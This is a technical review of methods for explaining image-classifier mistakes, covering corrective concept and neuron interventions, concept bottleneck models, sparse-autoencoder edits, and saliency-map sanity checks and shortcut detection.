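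The gap between 0.91 and 0.003 in the table may come more from how each method scales the concept vectors than from the finite step, and nonlinearity is probably not the main reason. For these experiments, Abid and colleagues retrained only the final classification layer, which is linear until it converts scores into probabilities. With two classes, ranking concepts by the change in probability after a finite step would be the same as ranking them by slope times step length. One-at-a-time CCE uses a different length, d_max, for each concept, while the sensitivity score treats all the vectors as equally long. With five classes, this argument is only approximate.

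The planted shortcuts are good evidence that CCE can find what a classifier depends on, but they don't test whether it can find features that the network failed to detect. The dogs in the test images had no snow around them, and the lower part of the network, which is the same in every scenario, may have encoded this correctly. The fault was in the final layer, which required snow. Snow therefore counts as an insufficient activation even though the network didn't miss any snow in the images.

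The same goes for a test with Granny Smith apples. Abid and colleagues gradually removed the colour from 25 photographs. On average, the score for adding "greenness" rose as the classifier became less sure of the label, although a few images didn't follow the trend. But the grey apples lacked green, so the classifier hadn't missed it. A test for missed features would need images like the zebra with faint stripes, where a person can see the feature but it is absent from the activations.

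### Skin and chest images

In two medical tests, the corrective change lowered a concept instead of raising it. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised 114 skin conditions with 20 per cent accuracy, and added eight concepts to the list, including blur, skin hair and dark skin. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and only 24 of dark skin. The classifier misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores.

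This fits the imbalance in the training data, and a dermatologist judged the explanations for the example images plausible. But Abid and colleagues don't report how often "dark skin type" appears for other conditions, or for a classifier trained on balanced data. Images of light skin wouldn't serve as a control, because the bounds forbid removing a concept that the SVM classifies as absent. The search also returned irrelevant concepts, such as "water" and "ashcan", for some skin images. Abid and colleagues suspect that the vectors for these concepts resemble skin textures missing from the list, and say that users can easily discard them. But users who discard whatever looks odd will also discard correct explanations they didn't expect.

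The other test used a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) trained on frontal chest X-rays from one hospital. Abid and colleagues examined 150 side-view images from another hospital that the classifier had got wrong. "Lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150 images, among concepts that included six clinical ones. They note that a cardiologist would expect a model trained without side views to have difficulty with them.

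The perfect score is less impressive if the upper part of this classifier was a single linear layer, as is usual. Lowering "lateral view" would then shift the pneumothorax score in the same direction for every image. This could correct missed cases or false alarms, but not both, so all 150 mistakes would have to be the same kind. The concepts would also rank in nearly the same order for every image, apart from the effect of the bounds, so 150 matching results would provide little more evidence than one.

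### The concept list and the right label

CCE can only identify concepts on the list it is given. Abid and colleagues tested this by deleting the planted concept from the list and running the search again. Without "bed", the top five concepts were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, and a person could probably guess "bed" from these. Without "snow", the top five were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, and few people would guess "snow" from those.

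The vectors depend on the example images. Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, learned each concept twice from different random sets of 30 positive and 30 negative images. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and the two sets of CCE scores often ranked the concepts very differently. Abid and colleagues used 100 images of each kind, which should make the vectors more consistent. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. If all the noise shrinks at that rate, going from 30 to 100 images would raise a similarity of 0.73 to about 0.90.

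More images don't help when two concepts usually occur together. For example, most pictures of grass are green, and many pictures of green things contain grass. When Kim and colleagues asked what would turn a Granny Smith apple into a strawberry, CCE gave "grass" a large negative score even though the picture contained no grass. The bounds should have prevented this, but they rely on the same SVM, which presumably classified the apple's green color as grass.

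Like the LSTM probes, an SVM direction may separate examples well but be a poor direction to push activations along. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that noise in such vectors can make concept sensitivity scores arbitrary. In a controlled test with known answers, one network's score for "wing" had the wrong sign. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead learns directions in pairs, one for detecting a concept and one for changing it.

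Kim and colleagues define concepts with text instead of example images. Their method, CounTEX, uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. It represents the concept "striped", for example, as the difference between the vectors for "a photo of striped object" and "a photo of object". Small networks translate between CLIP's space and the classifier's activations. To compare CounTEX with CCE, the researchers checked whether each method ranked attributes of the target class above attributes of the original class. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81 and CCE between 0.58 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The test used attributes that the animals really have, so an accurate explanation of a classifier that relied on snow to recognise dogs would score poorly.

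Unlike Abid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also made the suggested change in the picture. A classifier had labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and CounTEX's suggested correction was to add "water" and remove "field". When they used an image generator to replace the background with water, the label changed to "hippopotamus". Editing the picture tests the lower part of the network as well as the upper part, but this is a single image, and the generator may have altered other details.

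All these searches, like the 2018 intervention on the LSTM, need someone to supply the right answer, and they don't check whether it is right. When Kim and colleagues deliberately gave their method wrong targets for correctly classified images, it produced explanations of the same form.

### Raising "beard" in a face classifier

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen et al., 2025) builds named concepts into a sparse autoencoder. A vision-language model labels whether each concept appears in a training image, and a segmentation model marks where. One part of the autoencoder learns to predict both the label and the location from a layer's activations, giving each concept a score between 0 and 1. Another part learns to rebuild the activations from these predictions. Additional unnamed entries capture what the named concepts leave out.

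Ding and colleagues applied this to classifiers that label celebrity photographs as male or female. Photographs of men that a classifier labelled female often had low scores for concepts such as "beard", "mustache" and "adam's apple". The researchers raised the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple" to 1, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the classifier on them, which corrected many of the labels. For women labelled male, they set the same scores to 0. The change worked better in deeper layers of a vision transformer, but worked in both shallow and deep layers of a ResNet.

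Ding and colleagues conclude that ambiguous concept activations cause the errors. Their correction doesn't establish this, because they raised "beard" for every misclassified man, including any clean-shaven men, for whom a low score was correct. They could easily have separated the bearded men from the clean-shaven ones, since the vision-language model had already labelled the beards.

Another measurement provides some evidence for ambiguity. In the last ResNet layer examined, the entropy of the concept scores, a measure of their uncertainty, averaged 0.289 for wrong predictions and 0.249 for right ones. Poor photographs could also produce this difference by making both the concepts and the label harder to recognise.

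### Networks with named units

Unlike CCE and Concept-SAE, which attach names to an already trained network, a concept bottleneck model has named units from the start. It computes a score for each concept and then predicts the label from those scores, so a user can correct a wrong score and get a new prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading knee X-rays for arthritis and recognising 200 species of birds. The concept scores were more accurate than linear probes on ordinary networks.

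To correct a prediction with as few changes as possible, one has to decide which concept to change first. The usual rule starts with the concepts that have the largest weights. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, also take into account how wrong each score is:

gain = |∂f/∂c_k| × |c*_k − c_k|,

where c_k is the current score, c*_k is the corrected one and f is the output for the right class. Suppose "white throat" has a weight of 3 and a score of 0.8, while "striped chest" has a weight of 2 and a score of 0.1, and both should be 1. The gains are 0.6 and 1.8, so the rule corrects the chest first, although the throat has the larger weight. The procedure repeats until the label changes. On birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, it needed fewer corrections than ranking by weight.

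Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the minimal set of changes, which is true for a linear choice between two classes but not in general. With more classes, a correction that adds 2 to the scores of both the right class and its rival would rank above one that adds 1 to the right class alone, even though the first leaves the gap unchanged. The rule also doesn't use the image to find c*_k. For logistic regression, it sets c*_k to 1 if the right class has a positive weight on the concept and to 0 otherwise. This value therefore shows what the classifier would need to give the right label, which may differ from what the photograph contains.

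Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, come closer to using the photograph by raising only the units whose concepts an object detector had found in it. On ImageNet this corrected 41 per cent of the errors and made 2.67 per cent of the right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent. On birds it corrected 61 per cent of the errors and made 9.9 per cent of the right answers wrong. The benefit depended on raising the right units. When they shuffled the concept labels and raised the same number of units, accuracy fell to 81.1 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 53.5 per cent on birds.

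This is the best evidence in this group of studies that networks fail to encode features present in the image, but the correct answer may have leaked into the correction. When preparing the training data, Shi and colleagues had the detector look only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, every unit they raised was for a concept on that list. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this leak. A better control would be to have the detector look for concepts of the class the model wrongly predicted, and raise the units for any it found.

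*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts can increase the error, because the units for those concepts also carry other information. If the exact score for "striped chest" also holds clues about the shape of the beak, setting it to 1 erases those clues. In that case, the unit's name only partly describes what the rest of the model gets from it.

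A person can correct a model's concepts without knowing the right label. Someone who can't tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can still see that a bird's chest is striped. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants, who classified either sparrows or possibly fraudulent emails. In the groups that could edit concepts, participants changed wrong bird concepts 33 per cent of the time and right ones 5 per cent of the time. They classified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they had not. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they were right 82 per cent of the time with changes and 83 per cent without. About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did.

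## Raising individual neurons in an image classifier

*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) directly changes neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of using a concept list. This avoids having to collect example images or relearn concept vectors whenever the network changes. The search can also find features that are hard to name, such as the exact shape of a petal. But its output is a list of numbered neurons that someone has to interpret. Another problem is that when the layer above is linear, as it usually is, the correction reflects the classifier's decision rule more than the photograph.

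Here the upper part t is a single linear layer, which gives each class a score. Ju and colleagues use the same loss as Abid and colleagues, with the same two penalty strengths, but their change ω acts on neurons instead of concepts and has no bounds:

L(y, t(b(x) + ω)) + 0.1‖ω‖₁ + 0.01‖ω‖₂.

They read a positive ω_j as an insufficient activation of neuron j, and a negative one as an excessive activation.

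Each image has its own ω, so to find the neurons behind a whole class's errors, they take the top five neurons for each misclassified image and count how often each neuron appears. For example, a neuron in the top five for 12 of 40 misclassified images has a rate of 30 per cent. They then examine the neurons with a rate of at least 3 per cent.

### What a numbered neuron responds to

The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to look at the photographs that activate it most, but the answer then depends on the collection of photographs. For neuron 3 of a ResNet-18, the top photographs gave no hint that it also responds to spiders. Ju and colleagues therefore generate pictures. They start from noise and adjust the pixels to increase

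(CLIP similarity + ε) × (a + γ l_c).

Here a is the neuron's activation, l_c is the classifier's score for a chosen class c, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the class matters. The CLIP similarity measures how well the picture matches a text prompt naming the class, and ε is a small constant. A final step masks the parts of the picture that don't activate the neuron.

They include the class to separate the unrelated features that a single neuron often mixes. Neuron 0 of the same network responds to long diagonal lines in pictures for "suspension bridge", round holes in pictures for "manhole cover", and animal faces in pictures for "Shih-Tzu". Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, attribute this mixing to networks learning more features than they have dimensions, so that features have to share neurons.

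When features share neurons, raising one neuron can change several features at once. If, for example, whiskers lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in two neurons and fence bars along (0.8, −0.6), raising the first neuron by 1 adds 0.6 of whiskers and 0.8 of fence bars. If this corrects the label, the neuron was "insufficient", but we don't know which feature made the difference. Conditioning the neuron's picture on a class doesn't tell us either, because it shows how the neuron could contribute to that class, not what the neuron responded to, or failed to respond to, in the misclassified photograph.

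The pictures also push neurons beyond their ordinary range. After 400 steps, they produced an average activation of 32.9, compared with 25.2 for the top three real photographs. CLIP can also add content itself. The prompt "Image of a cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" could put Donald Trump's face next to the instrument. In a survey, eight computer-vision practitioners preferred these pictures to two alternatives 80 per cent of the time, but they were asked which picture was easiest to understand, so the survey didn't test whether the pictures were accurate.

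### The same correction for every image

Let w_R and w_W be the last layer's weights for the right class and the wrong one, and let g be the amount by which the wrong class's score exceeds the right one's. A change d closes the gap if

(w_R − w_W)·d = g.

Any part of d perpendicular to w_R − w_W makes the change longer without affecting the gap, so the shortest change has no such part:

d = g / ‖w_R − w_W‖² × (w_R − w_W).

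This is the same formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use, with w_R − w_W as the weights. The correction depends on the photograph only through g, a single number, so every image of class R that the classifier mistakes for class W gets a correction in the same direction, and only the length can vary.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes otters from beavers with three neurons, which respond to a slender body, brown fur and a flat tail. It mislabels two photographs of otters as beavers. In the first, the otter is curled up next to a flat piece of driftwood. In the second, the otter is stretched out with nothing flat in sight, but its fur is very brown. The otter and beaver scores are 2.5 and 5.5 for the first photograph, and 11.5 and 13 for the second.

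| | Slender body | Brown fur | Flat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter weights | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Beaver weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| First photograph: activations | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| First photograph: least-squares change | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Second photograph: activations | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Second photograph: least-squares change | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Second photograph: no activation below 0 | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
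| Second photograph: slender body also at most 2.0 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 |

The second correction is exactly half the first, although the classifier got the photographs wrong for different reasons. It implies that the flat-tail neuron is too active, when that neuron's activation is already zero.

With two classes, the same neurons still lead the ranking for every image, barring ties, even with the other penalty in NeuroInspect's loss. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to neuron j is −p(w_R,j − w_W,j), where p is the probability remaining on the wrong class. At the minimum, the penalties balance this slope, so neurons with larger weight differences get larger changes. p affects how many neurons change, but not their order.

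With more than two classes, the slope averages the weight differences over all the rival classes, weighted by the probability the classifier assigns to each. The photograph therefore affects the ranking only through those probabilities. A neuron that is often in the top five may simply separate the right class from its most common rival. Its frequent appearance is useful for finding a shortcut in the decision rule, but it is poor evidence that the network missed something in a particular photograph.

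Limiting the activations makes the explanation depend on the photograph again, as it did for concepts. If no activation may fall below zero, the second photograph's correction no longer changes the flat-tail neuron. If the slender-body neuron also can't exceed 2.0, for example because no ordinary photograph activates it more strongly, only the fur neuron can change. The first photograph's correction stays within both limits, so the two explanations now differ.

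Intervening earlier in the network has a similar effect. Suppose we change the input to each neuron's ReLU instead of its output, and the flat-tail neuron's input is −0.8 for the second photograph. Lowering it further does nothing, so the least-squares change is again (+0.60, −0.30, 0). In the first photograph the same neuron is active, so lowering its input helps. The earlier we intervene, the more ReLUs affect the slope, and which ones are active varies from image to image.

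Changing pixels directly also has a drawback, because it can change a classifier's output without visibly changing the image. The changes found by *DeepFool*, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed to fool classifiers, are often imperceptible. One of them switches the label from "whale" to "turtle" for a photograph that still plainly shows a whale.

### Weakening the neurons that people picked

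To test whether the neurons they found were responsible for the errors, Ju and colleagues edited the decision layer to weaken them. Setting a neuron to zero could worsen predictions for other classes that depend on it, so they instead retrained the decision layer on the original data with an added penalty. For each neuron, the penalty pulls the ratio p/p′ towards a target, usually 1, where p is the class's probability and p′ is its probability with the neuron set to zero. In the first otter photograph, "beaver" has a probability of 0.95 with the flat-tail neuron and 0.50 without it, a ratio of 1.9. A ratio of 1 means that the neuron no longer favours the class over the others.

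For the first test, Ju and colleagues reused the planted-shortcut design of Abid and colleagues in five scenarios and measured accuracy on images of the animal without the planted concept. They also ran the concept method before and after the edit to see how often the planted concept was still among its top three explanations.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy before (%) | Change after edit (points) | Change with simpler penalty (points) | Concept in top three, before → after (%) |
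|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with chair | 49.35 | +12.37 | −2.74 | 81.7 → 3.7 |
| Cat with book | 67.61 | +2.65 | −4.09 | 93.5 → 40.5 |
| Bird with sand | 58.51 | +19.27 | −6.53 | 94.4 → 89.3 |
| Dog with water | 39.22 | +3.22 | +4.65 | 85.0 → 41.7 |
| Cat with keyboard | 54.53 | +23.29 | +7.66 | 38.3 → 8.0 |

The simpler penalty shrinks the neuron's contribution to the one class, regardless of its effect on the others. It lowered accuracy in three scenarios, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Oddly, accuracy in the bird scenario rose by 19 points even though the concept method still attributed nearly nine in ten mistakes to sand. The test images in each scenario all belong to one class, so an edit that made the classifier more likely to answer "bird" would also raise the score. Ju and colleagues don't report results for the same edit on randomly chosen neurons, which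 would show how much the choice of neurons mattered.

Waterbirds is a harder test because it includes both classes on both backgrounds. In training, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land. The edit raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, from 66.04 to 68.38 per cent, while average accuracy fell only from 91.73 to 91.35 per cent. Worst-group accuracy reached 72.43 per cent when Ju and colleagues kept the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on its weaker class, but they don't report the unedited network's accuracy under the same selection. DISC, a method that uses an outside dataset of concepts, reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.64 per cent.

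These results relied on human judgment. For Waterbirds, Ju and colleagues looked at generated pictures for 30 of the network's 2,048 neurons and picked six that seemed to show water or forest. Since there are only two classes, the ranking of those neurons should depend on the decision layer's weights alone, so a person had to supply the knowledge that water isn't part of a waterbird. Ju and colleagues tried to automate this step with a score for how relevant a feature is to a class, but it failed for water and waterbirds because the two also occur together in the validation data.

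They used the same procedure on the worst class in two finer-grained datasets, picking three neurons from the top 30 each time. One neuron in the flower classifier responded to a watermark on the training photographs of sweet peas. Accuracy on the worst flower class rose from 33.33 to 58.33 per cent, but these percentages would fit a test set of only 12 photographs, in which case the classifier got three more right. The food result is more reliable because it comes from 250 test photographs of the worst class. Accuracy on them rose from 43.2 to 58.0 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent when the class was given more weight in training instead. In both datasets, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

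### Turning the changed activations into an image

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) train a generator to turn a classifier's activations back into images, so they can show the corrected photograph, which a generated picture of a neuron doesn't. They move the photograph's activations along w_R − w_W, the direction derived above, and decode points along the way. The same direction can change different photographs in different ways because each starts with different activations.

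Looking at the smallest correction often reveals little, though. Just past the boundary, a T-shirt gained the sleeves of a pullover, but Chowdhury and colleagues judged the other clothing examples and a blood-cell example to be adversarial, meaning that the label changed but the image didn't visibly change in a meaningful way. Going twice as far as the boundary made the differences visible. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator to produce images that the classifier labels as intended, so the classifier's agreement isn't independent evidence.

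Following the weight difference changes everything the classifier associates with a class at once. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of edit altered hair colour, gender and makeup together in a classifier trained to recognise blond hair. They instead change one direction at a time, and on ImageNet photographs they take the directions from a sparse autoencoder. They move a unit to the lowest or highest value seen in real images, whichever favours the other class. If this changes the prediction of a linear approximation of the classifier, they decode the result into an image. They then check that the real classifier's prediction also changes on the new image, and that the unit has moved in the intended direction when they encode that image again.

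These checks eliminated most of the apparent corrections. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs in which a jet of water identified the fireboat. Changing the water-jet unit flipped the approximate classifier's answer 444 times. The real classifier changed its answer on 109 of the decoded images, and 92 passed both checks. Changing a unit automatically labelled "hertfordshire" flipped the approximate classifier's answer 309 times, but only 4 of these flips passed. The decoder or the linear approximation may have caused some of the failures, so a failed check doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a unit.

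They then retrained the classifier on edited images in which only a shortcut had changed. Accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on photographs without a water jet, and from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on those with one. The gain was larger on photographs without a jet, where relying on the water-jet shortcut should do the most harm, so this is better evidence than a gain on one class. The paper's first author still had to decide which units were shortcuts, with help from the decoded images. For example, these images showed that a unit labelled "tracks" represented a view down receding rails, often with no train, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car.

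Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how much such images help in interpreting a sparse-autoencoder unit. They multiply the unit's activation z by γ in the image patches where it is strongest, which changes the patch's activations to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zv,

where v is the unit's direction. Then they decode the result. For one unit, the most strongly activating photographs suggested pale tail feathers, a tail pose or a bird in flight, but raising the unit just made the tail whiter.

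To measure the benefit, they gave a language model different explanations of a unit and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. On one set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3 per cent of the time after seeing photographs that strongly activated the unit. Adding photographs that barely activated it raised this to 73.0 per cent, and adding the decoded interventions raised it to 74.8 per cent. The interventions helped in seven of eight comparisons, but the ordinary photographs that barely activated the unit helped more.

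Multiplying z has no effect when z is zero, so the method can strengthen a feature that the network partly detected but can't add one that it missed altogether. This limits its use for diagnosing mistakes. Even for active units, the decoded image often fails to reflect the change. When Gu and colleagues re-encoded the images, the unit had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.0 per cent for units that summarise the whole image, which they changed indirectly by combining many patch-level units.

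The combination had to consist mostly of active units to work well. Of 128 patch-level units chosen by slope alone, 96 per cent were inactive throughout the relevant part of the image, and strong interventions became less stable. Following the full gradient was worse. At one strength, it raised the target unit by 342.5 inside the network, but after decoding and encoding again the unit was 18.5 lower than before. A push of the same size along 256 patch-level units chosen for both slope and activation raised the target unit by 99.8 inside the network and 33.9 after decoding and encoding again. The gradient probably produced an off-distribution activation that the decoder couldn't turn into a matching image. Relying on active units is a problem when looking for missed features, because those features are inactive.

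Changing one unit at a time may be part of the problem. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) edited microscope images of tissue to shift a classifier's answer, for instance from "normal" to "tumour". Changing a single sparse-autoencoder unit often produced visible artefacts or unrelated changes. Moving towards a whole pattern of units typical of the target tissue produced more realistic images. In a blinded comparison, pathologists rated these images above both alternatives, one of which was single-unit editing, in 55 of 60 readings. But changing a whole pattern doesn't show which unit the classifier needed. Motzkus and Bernhard edited individual units in self-driving models. Suppressing units associated with bad driving decisions, just before the part of the model that scores possible routes, improved measures such as collision avoidance and obeying traffic lights.

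## Saliency maps and feature attribution on the same questions

A corrective change identifies units or concepts inside the network, and someone still has to work out what they correspond to in the picture. Feature attribution divides the score for the network's answer among the parts of the input, often as a saliency map. It requires neither the right label nor a list of concepts. But it explains the score the network produced, and when the network makes a mistake, we usually want to know what would have produced a better one. Some saliency maps also depend very little on the network.

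### How the main methods score an input

Integrated gradients compares an input x with a baseline x̄ that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the score of input feature i as

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα,

where f is the network's output for a class. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies it by the distance travelled in that feature. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property known as completeness.

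In the toy zebra classifier, sharp stripes of contrast 0.9 make the stripes unit output 0.8, which adds 2.4 to the zebra-minus-dog score. The slope of the score with respect to contrast is 6 at that input, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 5.4, more than twice what the stripes added. Integrated gradients gives the correct value by averaging the slope as contrast rises from 0 to 0.9. The slope is 0 for the first five ninths of that path and 6 for the rest, which gives 0.9 × 6 × 4/9 = 2.4.

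For the misclassified zebra, whose stripes have a contrast of 0.4, the slope is zero along the whole path, so the stripes get 0. The spots get −2.5. If the baseline is instead a clear zebra with a contrast of 1 and no shade, the stripes get −3 and the spots still get −2.5, so the method does show that the stripes were too weak. Attribution misses absent features largely because the usual baseline is also a picture without them. But choosing a clear zebra as the baseline requires knowing that the animal is a zebra, as does making a corrective change.

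SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the n input features one at a time in random order, with baseline values for those not yet added. The score of feature i is the average change in the output when it arrives:

φ_i = Σ over S not containing i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The exact sum covers every subset S of the other features. A set of 20 features has about a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample.

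Occlusion is a simpler method that hides one region and records how much the output falls, but it can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a network gives "zebra" a score of 1 if it detects stripes on the neck or on the flank, and 0 otherwise. When both are visible, hiding only one doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. SHAP gives each 0.5, because each raises the output from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it is added first.

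Grad-CAM uses the channels of the last convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid of activations A^k. It averages the slope of the class score over the grid to get a weight a_k for each channel, then computes

map = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A^k).

The map shows where the channels that favour the class are active. If the stripes channel is zero everywhere, it adds nothing to the map, however much the class depends on it. The final ReLU also removes the regions that count against the class.

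None of these methods shows what would have to increase for the answer to be right, but occlusion can correct a mistake by hiding misleading evidence. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for a small set of image regions that together support an answer. They score a set S by its sufficiency, f(x_S), which is the model's output when only those regions are visible. A related measure, necessity, is 1 minus the output when only the other regions are visible.

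Gu and colleagues used one such mask per image and corrected 94 per cent of the cases they tested for one vision-language model and 96 per cent for another. The questions came from RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. Because there are only two possible answers, hiding part of a picture may turn a false "yes" into "no" whatever that part contained. The rates are therefore most informative when compared with those for random masks of the same size. A successful mask can locate misleading evidence, but it can't show that the model missed something, because it only removes evidence.

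### Scrambling the network's weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and compared each new map with the original.

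Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed the test.

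With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization stayed high. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Much of this follows from the formula, which multiplies by x_i − x̄_i. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in any network, so a white digit on a black background stays recognisable. The shape in such a map is therefore poor evidence about the network, and the signs are more informative.

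In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digits clearly, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures confounds the test. When a picture contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so two similar maps could both be accurate. They designed tasks in which the accurate maps should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77 per cent accuracy. In their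 examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network but both for a random network.

Yona and Greenfeld's results show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network. For an ordinary photograph of one object, though, its maps for trained and random networks still look alike. The evidence also consists of example maps compared by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues say misleads people. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed it on their tasks. They don't conclude that the maps are reliable.

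Later work mostly kept the test as a minimum requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tried, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes both randomisation tests in its review of evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on its own maps. A map that fails is of little use for debugging, and even one that passes may be wrong about why the network made a particular mistake.

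### Looking for planted shortcuts

Planting a known shortcut is a harder test because it shows whether the explanation identifies the actual cause of an error. In experiments of this kind by Abid and colleagues, the concept method ranked the cause among its top three concepts 95 per cent of the time, but the list of concepts it ranked always included the cause. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether saliency maps could reveal shortcuts without such a list in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

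In one study, researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on five datasets. In the most biased versions of these datasets, an irrelevant feature matched the label in 98 per cent of the training images. For photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, this feature was the opacity of a watermark in the corner. The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units one layer at a time, from the top layer down to the pixels. Individual maps often showed the problem clearly, with high scores on the watermark and sometimes none on the mouth.

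A few maps can't show how often a classifier relies on the watermark. Delzer and Bender therefore used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar attribution maps. Each group should correspond to one way the classifier reaches an answer. They then checked how well the groups matched the planted feature.

The groups were nearly perfect when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. They were less accurate for the watermark. Only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, Delzer and Bender found no usable groups. SpRAy sometimes grouped images by something else, such as the background colour of a portrait or a black bar across a few tissue images. These could be real shortcuts that nobody had planted,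 but the datasets have no labels for checking this.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the groups by hand, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. The results may also understate how well SpRAy works when exceptions to the shortcut are common, because in all the datasets except one, the smallest group had only 10 of the 1,000 training and validation images.

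Bender and colleagues also compared ways of removing the shortcuts. In six of nine cases, the method with the best average accuracy across groups was one that makes small changes to images until the classifier's label flips. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has really changed, and the images whose correct label is still the same are used as new training data. For the squares, this raised average group accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent. But the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, used in place of a human expert, and Bender helped develop the method.

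Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, compared saliency maps with direct changes to a picture. They trained one classifier on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on unbiased data. They then used an image-editing model to gradually change an animal's fur colour, and tested how well each method predicted whether the classifier's answer would change. For the two biased classifiers, Penzel and Denzler's own score was right 82 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 68 per cent for Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and two other methods.

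The comparison favours Penzel and Denzler's score because it measures the average change in the classifier's output at each step of the edit, which makes it much easier to predict whether the answer changes than it is from a map. To make predictions from the maps, they measured how much each one changed between the original and the edited picture. For the unbiased classifier, all six map-based methods scored between 84.7 and 84.8 per cent, which suggests that the best strategy for that classifier was to predict "no change" nearly every time. The experiment still shows that a map can highlight an animal's fur without revealing whether the fur's colour affects the classifier's answer. Penzel and Denzler describe their method as a complement to saliency maps, not a replacement.

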